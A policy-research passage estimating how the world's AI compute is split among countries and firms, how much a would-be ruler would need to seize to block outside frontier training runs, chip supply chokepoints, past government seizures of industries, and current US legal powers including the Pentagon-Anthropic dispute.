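Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* describes a site that the Chinese developer Z.ai has built entirely with domestic chips. The article cites Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed source. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of IT power would support almost half a million H100e, but Z.ai has switched on only part of the site.

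### China's owners and the Chinese state

Large internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own or rent much of China's AI compute, as do Huawei and the three state-owned telecom carriers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds in China, run by more than 60 operators. One tenant, very likely ByteDance, leases a fifth of the national capacity.

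Unlike someone without state power, the Chinese government would not have to deal with those companies one at a time. It owns the carriers outright, and state investors hold 1 percent "golden" stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a senior official, Ding Xuexiang, leads both the Communist Party's science and technology commission and the group that steers chip policy. That group approves mergers and directs research money to private companies.

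Beijing is also trying to run the country's compute as a single system. A national computing network, launched in 2022, is meant to pool capacity. A draft plan would put $295 billion into a national grid of AI data centers that would use 80 percent domestic chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). If the state completed such a grid, it could redirect compute through the network's ordinary management, without visibly seizing any company.

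For now, the Chinese government's control over the companies is greater than its ability to make them build quickly. China Mobile, the country's largest carrier, plans to spend over 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) on compute in 2027. But Sean (2026) reports in *China Mobile AI Cards* that only 13.6 percent of its AI projects for this year were running in November, mainly because of the wait for grid connections.

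### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, often in Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure assumes that Chinese customers could have rented everything that American laboratories had not, and the author thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's figures of about 1 million H100e this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

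This compute adds little to what Beijing could hold in a confrontation, because the host country controls the building and the owner can cut off the service. A supplier can also restrict Chinese use. In November 2026, Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese use, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The forecast for 2027 predates that quota and now looks too high.

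### The count by government

According to Epoch AI's chip data, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. The shares are similar for known clusters. In May 2025, about three quarters of the compute in Epoch AI's cluster database was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. *Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, used 482 clusters from the same database and gives 77.6 percent for the United States and 10.8 percent for China.

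The US government can reach some of the compute outside the United States through American parent companies. Seven American firms (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) owned 78 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They held at least 6 percent of the world total abroad, since they would own that much there even if every chip on American soil were theirs. American companies own at most 18 percent abroad, which is all the compute in neither the United States nor China. These limits are approximate because the ownership and location datasets cover slightly different stocks of chips.

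| Government | On its own soil | Added through its companies abroad | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 6 to 18 points | 10 to 22% |
| China | about 10% | Probably little | close to 90% |
| France | under 2.5% | Very little | over 97% |

The figure for France is an upper limit. Europe 2031 finds that most European AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, which leaves France with less than half of Europe's 5 percent of the world total. It projects that France will have 37 percent of Europe's capacity by 2031, or about 2 percent of the world's. The Netherlands has more influence over future chips through the lithography company ASML than any of its neighbors has through data centers.

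Capturing the US government would be enough to seize half of the world's AI compute. It would also be enough for three quarters if American parent companies obeyed orders about their foreign sites. Reaching nine tenths would probably require capturing China's government as well. Capturing firms instead would take three or four for half of the compute and six or seven for three quarters.

AI compute is more concentrated than data centers in general. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 GW of data center capacity of every kind and China 24 GW, out of about 111 GW worldwide. China would then have 22 percent of the world's data center capacity, but it has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which suggests that it is shorter of good chips than of buildings.

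The US government has less secure control over compute that American companies hold abroad than over compute at home. If it ordered Oracle to shut its Batam site, Indonesia could send police to keep the site open, and local staff would have to choose whom to obey. A host government that acted quickly could keep the chips, though it might struggle to run them without the owner's software and engineers.

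### Whether this compute is an independent reserve

How independent public and foreign compute would be in a seizure of the big American companies depends on who carries it out. El Capitan has more than half of the capacity of the four public machines above. A company's chief executive who tried to take power would not control it, but a president who did so would already head the government that owns it.

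Europe's public machines are owned independently of Washington, but they total only about 40,000 H100e, and their owners' budgets will not close the gap with the biggest American technology companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments worldwide to put almost $1 trillion into data centers this year, two thirds of it from those American companies. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, has £500 million, about a thousandth of what the American companies are expected to spend this year. Even Alibaba plans to invest only about $53 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

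Dependence on American chips matters less on the first day than later. Installed chips keep working without approval from Nvidia or the US government, but their owner may be unable to replace them or add more. If the world's stock tripled again in a year and a country with 5 percent received nothing new, its share would fall to under 2 percent. The Gulf projects are the most exposed because the chips for most of their planned capacity still need American export licenses.

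China is the one country with both a large stock of AI compute and its own chip industry, but that industry is still far behind. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

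So the only sizable reserve of compute that an American ruler could neither switch off nor keep from getting new chips belongs to companies under the Chinese state. It could limit what that ruler could do to China, but it would be of little use to American courts, state governments or opposition parties unless Beijing let them use it, which would make them dependent on Beijing.

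## What could be done with the compute left outside a seizure?

If someone seized 95 percent of the world's AI compute today, about 1.8 million H100e would remain outside. If pooled, that would be enough to train six models at once, each on the likely scale of this year's largest. Holding most of the world's chips therefore does not stop other people from training frontier models. Stopping them depends on how much capacity one run needs, how well scattered owners can work together and, within a year, who gets the newly made chips.

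### How much capacity one run needs

The run threshold follows from a short formula:

capacity needed = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and Epoch AI has listed it as the largest known training run. An H100 does at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. In training, a chip reaches only a fraction of its peak speed, called its utilization, mostly because it has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. At 30 percent utilization, an H100 completes about 4.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of Grok 4's size needs about 108,000 H100e to finish in that time.

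Developers don't disclose the size of this year's training runs. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) infers that the initial training of the largest current models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. This estimate comes from a single commentator, but nobody seems to have published a better one. Based on this estimate, the threshold is 282,000 H100e.

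The true figure could well be higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used for frontier training is growing fivefold a year. Seventeen months of growth at that rate since Grok 4 would bring the largest runs to nearly 5 × 10^27 operations, about ten times Grok 4's total, and raise the threshold to about 1.08 million H100e.

The threshold for Nesov's run also depends on utilization, falling from 422,000 H100e at 20 percent to 211,000 at 40 percent. Training with 16-bit numbers would double the threshold, because an H100 processes them at half the speed of 8-bit numbers, though Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit.

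Time makes the biggest difference, because an owner with too little compute to train a model in 90 days could still train it more slowly. A nine-month run would need only 94,000 H100e. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, according to Epoch AI, since a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. But outsiders whom a ruler had cut off from new chips would have less reason to hurry, because waiting would not bring them better hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a full year as a soft upper limit, which would lower the threshold to 69,000 H100e.

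### Sites that could do it alone

The table applies the 90-day threshold to the sites that Epoch AI tracks. The shares assume a world total of 36 million H100e.

| Training run, operations | Run threshold, H100e | Share of world compute | Tracked sites large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 108,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 (Nesov's estimate for 2026) | 282,000 | 0.8% | 9 or 10 |
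| 5 × 10^27 (ten times Grok 4) | 1,083,000 | 3.0% | 1, at most 3 |

Epoch AI's June table has 25 sites at or above the threshold for the smallest run. At least two more have passed it since, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and another seven were due to by early December. Sites missing from the table might not add many, since a lot of them are probably under 100 megawatts, which is just too small for this run.

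Only Colossus 2 clearly has enough compute for the largest run. Stargate Abilene, at 1,019,000 H100e, is 6 percent short, well within the error of the estimate. If the run could take 120 days, Abilene would qualify, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus would barely qualify.

A ruler who seizes the largest sites first needs between eleven and seventeen to hold half of tracked compute, but about thirty to prevent anyone else from doing a training run the size of Grok 4's. Prevention takes more sites because the ruler has to seize every site large enough for the run, however much compute they already hold. Fewer sites can support larger runs, so the number falls to about ten for Nesov's run and to between one and three for a run ten times the size of Grok 4's.

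Seizing these numbers of sites would protect a ruler less than it seems. Suppose a ruler took the ten largest sites to prevent a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations. One Google campus outside the ten had about 220,000 H100e in June and could complete the same run in 115 days, so the ten captures would have delayed the outsiders by less than a month. Preventing such a run for nine months would take more than thirty captures.

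The counts also assume that an owner could use a whole site for one job. Epoch AI cautions that data centers often run many workloads at once or serve several users. In an emergency, an owner could presumably suspend the other work, though this would break contracts with customers.

Fewer and fewer sites may be able to complete a frontier run alone. Epoch AI expects no campus to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, while training runs keep growing. Nesov projects a run of 2 × 10^28 operations in 2028, which would need 4.3 million H100e for 90 days. Meta's Hyperion, the largest campus planned for that year, is due to have slightly fewer. By then most developers would have to train for longer or link several sites, so the number of sites that can complete a run alone would be a poor measure of who can train a frontier model.

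### Firms that could link their own sites

Some developers already train across sites. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Once a firm can link its data centers, a ruler has to capture every firm whose total capacity reaches the threshold.

At the end of 2025, each of the seven large owners (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) had more than 282,000 H100e. Denial would therefore require capturing at least seven firms, and probably several more, whereas three or four were enough for a majority of the world's AI compute. Some Chinese companies and other owners of big sites may also have more than 282,000 H100e. A campus at Lake Mariner in New York State, whose chips Epoch AI attributes to the cloud company Fluidstack, grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e at the end of October.

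Increasing the size of a run rules out far more sites than firms. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had more than 1.08 million H100e a year ago. Oracle and SpaceX have since passed that level, and CoreWeave, which had about 850,000 then, probably has too. A run ten times larger would cut the number of capable sites from about thirty to at most three, but the same seven firms could still carry it out.

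China's compute would also remain outside the seizure. If the Chinese government pooled the country's 2 to 3 million H100e, it could train between seven and ten models of Nesov's size at once. Training one of them at Huawei's Horinger campus alone would take more than ten months, so China would need to link several sites. Even if an American ruler captured all seven large owners, the Chinese government could still carry out a frontier training run.

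If everyone outside the seizure could pool their chips, the ruler would have to take more than 99.2 percent of the world's AI compute to prevent a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and 97 percent to prevent one of 5 × 10^27. Seizing any feasible list of firms would fall short of both figures, because the last few percent are spread across dozens of small cloud companies, laboratories and foreign projects.

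### What five percent could train

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e. A seizure of 95 percent would have left a million, enough for nine simultaneous runs of Grok 4's size, three of the size Nesov estimates, or one ten times Grok 4's size that lasted just over three months. Today the remainder would be 1.8 million, enough for sixteen runs of Grok 4's size, six of Nesov's estimated size, or one ten times Grok 4's size.

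These totals assume that owners pool their compute. If twenty owners each had 50,000 of the million H100e and could not work together, each would need about 195 days for a run of Grok 4's size and well over a year for one of Nesov's. None could produce a current frontier model in a useful time, but they could easily reproduce older ones. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each of the twenty owners would have around a tenth of that site's capacity, so each could complete about two a month.

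Some of the compute left outside a seizure would not be in data centers. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 4 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, which is fourteen times the threshold for Nesov's run. Soldiers who occupied every operating site would have missed all of them, but someone who controlled the buyers could have redirected the deliveries.

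### Whether scattered owners could train one model

Pooling is hardest for owners with no dedicated network between them. Independent owners might have connections of 10 gigabits per second, a thousandth of the speed between the two linked campuses in the earlier example. The exchange that took those campuses 1.6 seconds would take them 27 minutes, while a training step lasts perhaps 20 seconds.

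Researchers reduce the time spent exchanging results by doing it less often. Each owner trains a complete copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then the owners average their changes. They can also round the numbers they send, which halves or quarters the data. At one byte per weight, an exchange for a model with a trillion weights takes about 13 minutes. Exchanging once every 500 steps, or a little under three hours, therefore adds about 8 percent to the training time. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each operation.

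The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that it released in November 2024. Thirty independent suppliers contributed machines on three continents, with up to 14 machines working at a time. The project cut communication about 400-fold by exchanging results only every 100 steps and rounding them. The chips spent between 83 and 96 percent of the time computing, so distance slowed training fairly little. Separate participants also trained Covenant-72B, a model from early 2026 with 72 billion weights, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments).

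Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 both used far less training compute than frontier models. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B that gives about 4.8 × 10^23, or roughly 1/2,700 of Nesov's estimate for this year's largest run. A hundred H100s could complete that training in 90 days. Covenant-72B used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, which took about 6 × 10^22 some sixteen months earlier. Frontier runs grow at about the same pace, and two projects are not enough to show that the gap is closing.

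They do show that the method works among strangers with ordinary connections. A few dozen cloud companies with tens of thousands of chips each would be in a much better position, though nobody has publicly tested the method at that scale. Nesov estimates that this year's largest models have around 10 trillion weights. At that size, exchanges would take ten times as long as in the example, and the owners would want 100-gigabit-per-second connections. Training typically requires about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so each owner would need the memory of some 2,000 H100s to hold a full copy. Large cloud companies have that, but most universities don't. The participants would also have to trust each other's results, and a ruler who controlled the telecommunications companies could try to cut the links.

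### What a developer needs besides one run

A final training run uses a small part of the compute needed to build a frontier model. Most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other laboratories. It compared research spending with spending on final runs at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, matching each period's spending to the models released a quarter later because companies pay for compute months before a release.

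Suppose a final run takes a fifth of a developer's research compute, and research takes half of its total compute, as at OpenAI. A developer with a run threshold of 282,000 H100e would then need 1.4 million for research and 2.8 million in total. A remainder of 1.8 million H100e could support one such developer's research, but could not also serve its hundreds of millions of users.

Courts, opposition parties or state governments that wanted their own model would not need to serve that many users. They could also run fewer experiments by copying methods already known to work, particularly if researchers left the captured companies and took their knowledge with them. Or they could skip most of the training by starting from a model whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI judged in May that open models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind the frontier in quality.

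How well the outsiders could run a large model would depend on which chips they had left. To produce each word, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. A very large model has to be split over a chain of machines, and each machine adds delay. Nesov calculates that systems built from H100s can serve models of up to about 1.3 trillion weights at a comfortable speed, while racks of Nvidia's later GB200 can serve up to 27 trillion. If a ruler took the newest campuses and left the older ones, the outsiders might be able to train a model with 10 trillion weights but would have to run it slowly. They could train a smaller, less capable model instead.

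### How growth dilutes a seizure

A captured share of compute shrinks unless the ruler keeps adding chips. If a ruler starts with a share s of world compute, the total grows by a factor of g each year, and all the new chips go to others, then the ruler's share after t years is s ÷ g^t. If s is 70 percent, about what the five hyperscalers own, and g is 2.5, the share falls to 28 percent after one year and 11 percent after two.

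That growth rate is realistic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would reduce the ruler's share from 70 percent to 27 percent. At that pace, the ruler would lose the majority in a little over four months. To hold half after a year, the ruler would need to obtain about 38 percent of the new chips.

A seized share of the world's capacity to run AI agents would shrink faster. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same period, because newer chips have better memory and faster links as well as more arithmetic speed. At that rate, a ruler with 70 percent of the capacity and no new chips would have about 15 percent a year later. This loss would matter most to someone who seized compute to replace soldiers and officials with AI.

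A ruler would probably have more time than the formula suggests, because many of the new chips are meant for buildings that the captured companies are putting up. Outsiders would have to find other buildings and electricity for them. But many governments and large companies could pay for a site like Lake Mariner if someone would sell them the chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of that site, which is just above the threshold for Nesov's run, at $8 billion. Abilene, which is just below the threshold for a run ten times Grok 4's, cost about $31 billion.

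Outsiders cut off from new chips would fall behind in the same way. If the largest runs grew fivefold in the next year, the threshold would rise from 282,000 to 1.4 million H100e, and a remainder of 1.8 million could support one run instead of six. After another year of growth at that rate, it could support none within 90 days. Both sides would therefore need new chips, and after a year or two, who had received those chips would matter more than how many the ruler had seized on the first day.

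### Who supplies new chips

Lasting control requires influence over the companies that make AI chips. Their number depends on the stage of production:

| Stage | Main firms outside China | Firms to capture to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | 4 or 5 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 |
| Lithography machines | ASML | 1 |

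The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes sales data in which Huawei is the only Chinese seller. The designers in the table are the other sellers in those data, plus Broadcom.

Capturing TSMC alone could stop nearly all new supply outside China. Capturing ASML would work much more slowly, since chip factories could keep using the lithography machines they already have. Stopping only one chip designer would leave a lot of new supply from the others. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, enough for seven runs of Nesov's size. If outsiders received one such quarter's output, they would gain more compute than the 5 percent that the seizure had left them.

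A ruler who wants new chips, and not just to keep them from others, needs a designer, TSMC, at least one memory maker, and ASML engineers who service the machines to all keep working. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. Their governments could refuse to supply a usurper in Washington, and a usurper in any other capital would face the same problem with American designers.

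The chip designers are a better target for someone who already controls large American firms, because two of them are also among the largest owners of chips. By adding Nvidia and AMD to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, a ruler would control five firms that hold about half of the existing chips and design nearly all the new ones outside China. Meta and OpenAI could try to order their own chips from TSMC, but getting a new design into mass production usually takes years. The ruler would also need TSMC, which is beyond the direct reach of American police, to fill orders, so in practice the seizure would require at least six firms.

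If the ruler could halt chip production but not take the outsiders' chips, the captured share would stop shrinking, but better algorithms would let the outsiders do more with their chips every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the 1.8 million H100e that can train six models of this year's standard now could train nineteen a year later.

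## How have governments taken control of concentrated industries, and what powers exist now?

Governments that took over whole industries in the past century usually gave orders to companies and left their managers in place. The number of companies mattered less than one might expect. President Wilson took control of more than 500 railroads in a day, but the Dutch government still can't fully control one chipmaker.

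| | US railroads, 1917 | US telephones, 1918 | US steel, 1952 | Nexperia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Over 500 | AT&T and thousands of small companies | Over 80 | 1 |
| Sites | About 240,000 miles of line | Thousands of exchanges | Most of the country's steel mills | Five main factories, none in the Netherlands |
| Order | Proclamation under a 1916 law | Proclamation under a law passed that month | Executive Order 10340, with no specific law behind it | Ministerial order under a 1952 law, then a court order |
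| Who ran the plants | Railroad officers and staff | AT&T's managers and staff | The companies' own presidents | Existing staff, but the Chinese unit broke away |
| Resistance | Little | One telegraph company, some states, a strike | Lawsuits within hours | Chinese export ban, lawsuits in two countries |
| End | Returned after 26 months | Returned after 12 months | Supreme Court reversal after 8 weeks | Unresolved |

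### Railroads and telephones

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War. Freight was piling up outside the eastern ports and coal was running short. Wilson used a law that let him take possession of transport systems in wartime, and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo kept nearly two million workers in their jobs and raised their pay. In May 1918 he replaced the companies' presidents with federal managers, but he picked most of them from the railroads' own officers.

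The railroad owners had little reason to fight the takeover because Congress promised them rent equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, a total of around $900 million a year. The government lost over $1 billion on the arrangement and returned the lines in March 1920, although the rail unions wanted public ownership to continue.

The federal government then took over the telephone system in August 1918. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the Post Office to own the telephones, agreed on terms with AT&T's president, and AT&T's managers carried on as before. Clarence Mackay, who ran the Postal Telegraph company, resisted until Burleson removed him in March 1919. Several states challenged Burleson's higher telephone rates, but the Supreme Court sided with the federal government. New England's telephone operators went on strike for higher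 pay in April 1919 and won a raise within a week.

Wilson took over the railroads and the telephones with one proclamation each, so the number of owners made no difference to the takings, but it did matter when the government later settled terms with them. One contract with AT&T covered well over half of the country's telephones, whereas the Railroad Administration had to deal with hundreds of companies and was still settling their claims years later.

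### The steel seizure of 1952

The U.S. steel industry in 1952 was about as concentrated as AI compute is now. U.S. Steel, Bethlehem and Republic had roughly half of the country's capacity, so seizing half would have required capturing about three firms. The Korean War was under way, and the United Steelworkers had called a strike for April 9 after months of failed talks over wages and prices.

On the evening of April 8, President Harry Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which told Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and operate them. Sawyer did this by telegram, without sending soldiers. He told the presidents of more than 80 companies that the government now had possession and directed them to keep running their plants as operating managers for the United States. They obeyed under protest, so the government took formal possession of most of the industry overnight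 without replacing the people who ran it. The union called off the strike.

The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. A day later Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, attacked the seizure in a national broadcast. In court, a government lawyer argued that only elections and impeachment limited what a president could do in an emergency. District Judge David Pine rejected this on April 29 and ordered Sawyer to give the mills back. The workers walked out at once, an appeals court suspended Pine's order the next day, and the workers returned. When the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, it let the seizure continue but barred Sawyer from changing wages without the companies' consent, which took away his main means of settling the dispute.

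On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered allowing seizures in labor disputes and decided against it. Two laws let a president take private property under set conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One of these laws was the original Defense Production Act of 1950, whose procedure the government considered too slow for the crisis.

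Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been more influential. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the act, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. The steel seizure fell in the weakest category.

Truman returned the mills the same day. The union then began the strike he had tried to prevent, which lasted 53 days. The case is more reassuring about courts than about companies, because every company president on Sawyer's list had kept the mills running for the government. The seizure worked for eight weeks and ended because a court ruled against it and Truman obeyed.

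### Nexperia and the limits of controlling a parent

Nexperia makes cheap, basic chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. It is based in the Netherlands and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes chips in Germany and Britain, then packages and tests them in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. Its plant in Dongguan, China, handled about 70 percent of its output.

In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before, because he feared that Zhang Xuezheng, chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia, was moving technology and production to China. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions for a year. In October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for corporate disputes, suspended Zhang and put nearly all the Nexperia shares held by Wingtech, its Chinese owner, under a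 custodian. Together, these measures gave the Dutch authorities about as much control over the group's Dutch parent company as a government can have without owning it.

The Dutch authorities didn't gain control of Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. China banned exports from it, and Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff that they could refuse instructions from the Netherlands. Headquarters then stopped sending the plant silicon wafers. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. China eased the ban in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, but the court's measures stayed in place.

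Nexperia has since come closer to splitting in two. By the end of August 2026, a Dongguan court had ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, and had frozen Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to a Wingtech filing described in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports Nexperia's allegation that they had set up a competing supply chain in China. The defendants include Zhang and Nexperia's own Chinese unit, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026), and a Dutch court has also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU.

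The Enterprise Chamber added more restrictions on November 11, including a demand that Wingtech and related parties withdraw certain claims in China. They face penalties of up to €300 million if they disobey. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

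Counting Nexperia as one firm therefore understates what the Dutch government would have needed to control all of its production. It would also have needed the cooperation of Beijing, or at least of the managers in Dongguan. An American ruler could face the same problem at the foreign campuses of American cloud companies, and on a far larger scale at TSMC.

### What a US president can order today

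The Defense Production Act is the most usable law for obtaining compute. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes its main compulsory powers. The president can require a company to perform defense contracts ahead of all others, which agencies do routinely, including for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defense. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum between military and civilian production.

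Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. Some federal agencies believe they can make a company supply something it doesn't normally sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow this. The Commerce Department's rules also let companies turn down orders for items or services they don't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

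This dispute matters more for AI developers than for the owners of chips. Retraining a model to remove its restrictions looks like making a new product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent out computing power, so an order to put government jobs first would be much easier to defend legally. The government could go further by allocating capacity. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can make a company reserve capacity for expected defense orders, or cap how much of its capacity goes to a given use. A cap on frontier training could deny compute without soldiers, at least for chips within reach of American law. But before controlling the general civilian market for a material, the president has to find that it is scarce and critical to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption.

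Willfully disobeying the Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but the prison term could worry its executives. The Act also protects companies that comply from liability to customers they fail to serve as a result, which removes one reason to refuse. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, considers the Act so heavy-handed that a truly socialist president should study it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes administrations of both parties for stretching "national defense" to subsidize industries they favor. Congress has to renew the Act periodically. When Rozenshtein wrote, the latest renewal ran through September 2026. The Trump administration was still using the Act in October to fund fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense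 Production Act* (2026).

The Act no longer lets a president take possession of a factory. Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Other laws come closer to a true seizure, but each fits data centers awkwardly:

| Power | What it might allow | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priorities | Running government jobs first | Little, for services a company already sells |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | Reserving capacity or capping a use | Hardly tested in 70 years |
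| Selective Service Act | Taking over a plant whose owner refuses a military order | It covers "articles or materials", and computing may be neither |
| Communications Act | Closing or taking over wire communication facilities in war or under threat of war | Whether a data center is such a facility |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Most large US sites have American owners |
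| Condemnation | Forced purchase of a site | Congress must authorize it |

A president can declare a national emergency alone, and Congress usually needs a veto-proof majority to end one. But a declaration only unlocks powers already in law, and courts have lately read those laws narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that three of the justices saw no exception for emergency laws to the rule that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates vast powers. A president who relied on the Communications Act to take over data centers would face the same objection.

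The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, even if it takes only temporary control. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay the Pewee Coal Company for operating losses during a wartime seizure of its mine, even though the company's own officials had kept running it. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $3,300 a month per H100e. At that rent, half of the world's AI compute would cost nearly $60 billion a month. Older chips rent for less, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still strain a lawful government. Owners generally sue for compensation after the taking, so a usurper who expects to control the courts by then can ignore the debt.

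Compensation is also less certain when a seizure is illegal. Truman's lawyers argued that the steel companies could sue for damages later. The Court answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for property that officials had taken unlawfully, which was one reason to stop the seizure at once.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest thing to a modern test began as a contract dispute between the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic, which refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on February 24, 2026. If it did not, he would label the company a supply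 chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He never carried out the threat to use the Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential while calling it a danger.

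The ban on contractors is the most relevant part for counting owners of compute, because Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, supplied most of Anthropic's compute. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the ban, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the chips it needed to operate. One order to a few suppliers could therefore have shut down a leading developer without the government physically seizing a data center. Endrias and Rozenshtein compared Hegseth's approach to the start of a "partial nationalization" of the AI industry, in which the government either takes the technology or destroys the company.

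Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, given it no chance to respond, and misapplied a law about sabotage to an open disagreement. She canceled the designation under that law and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

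Anthropic cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order agencies to drop its products, but Lin ruled that it had not shown this, partly because its argument about the relevant laws was underdeveloped. A president has more freedom in choosing what the government buys than in taking over a mill.

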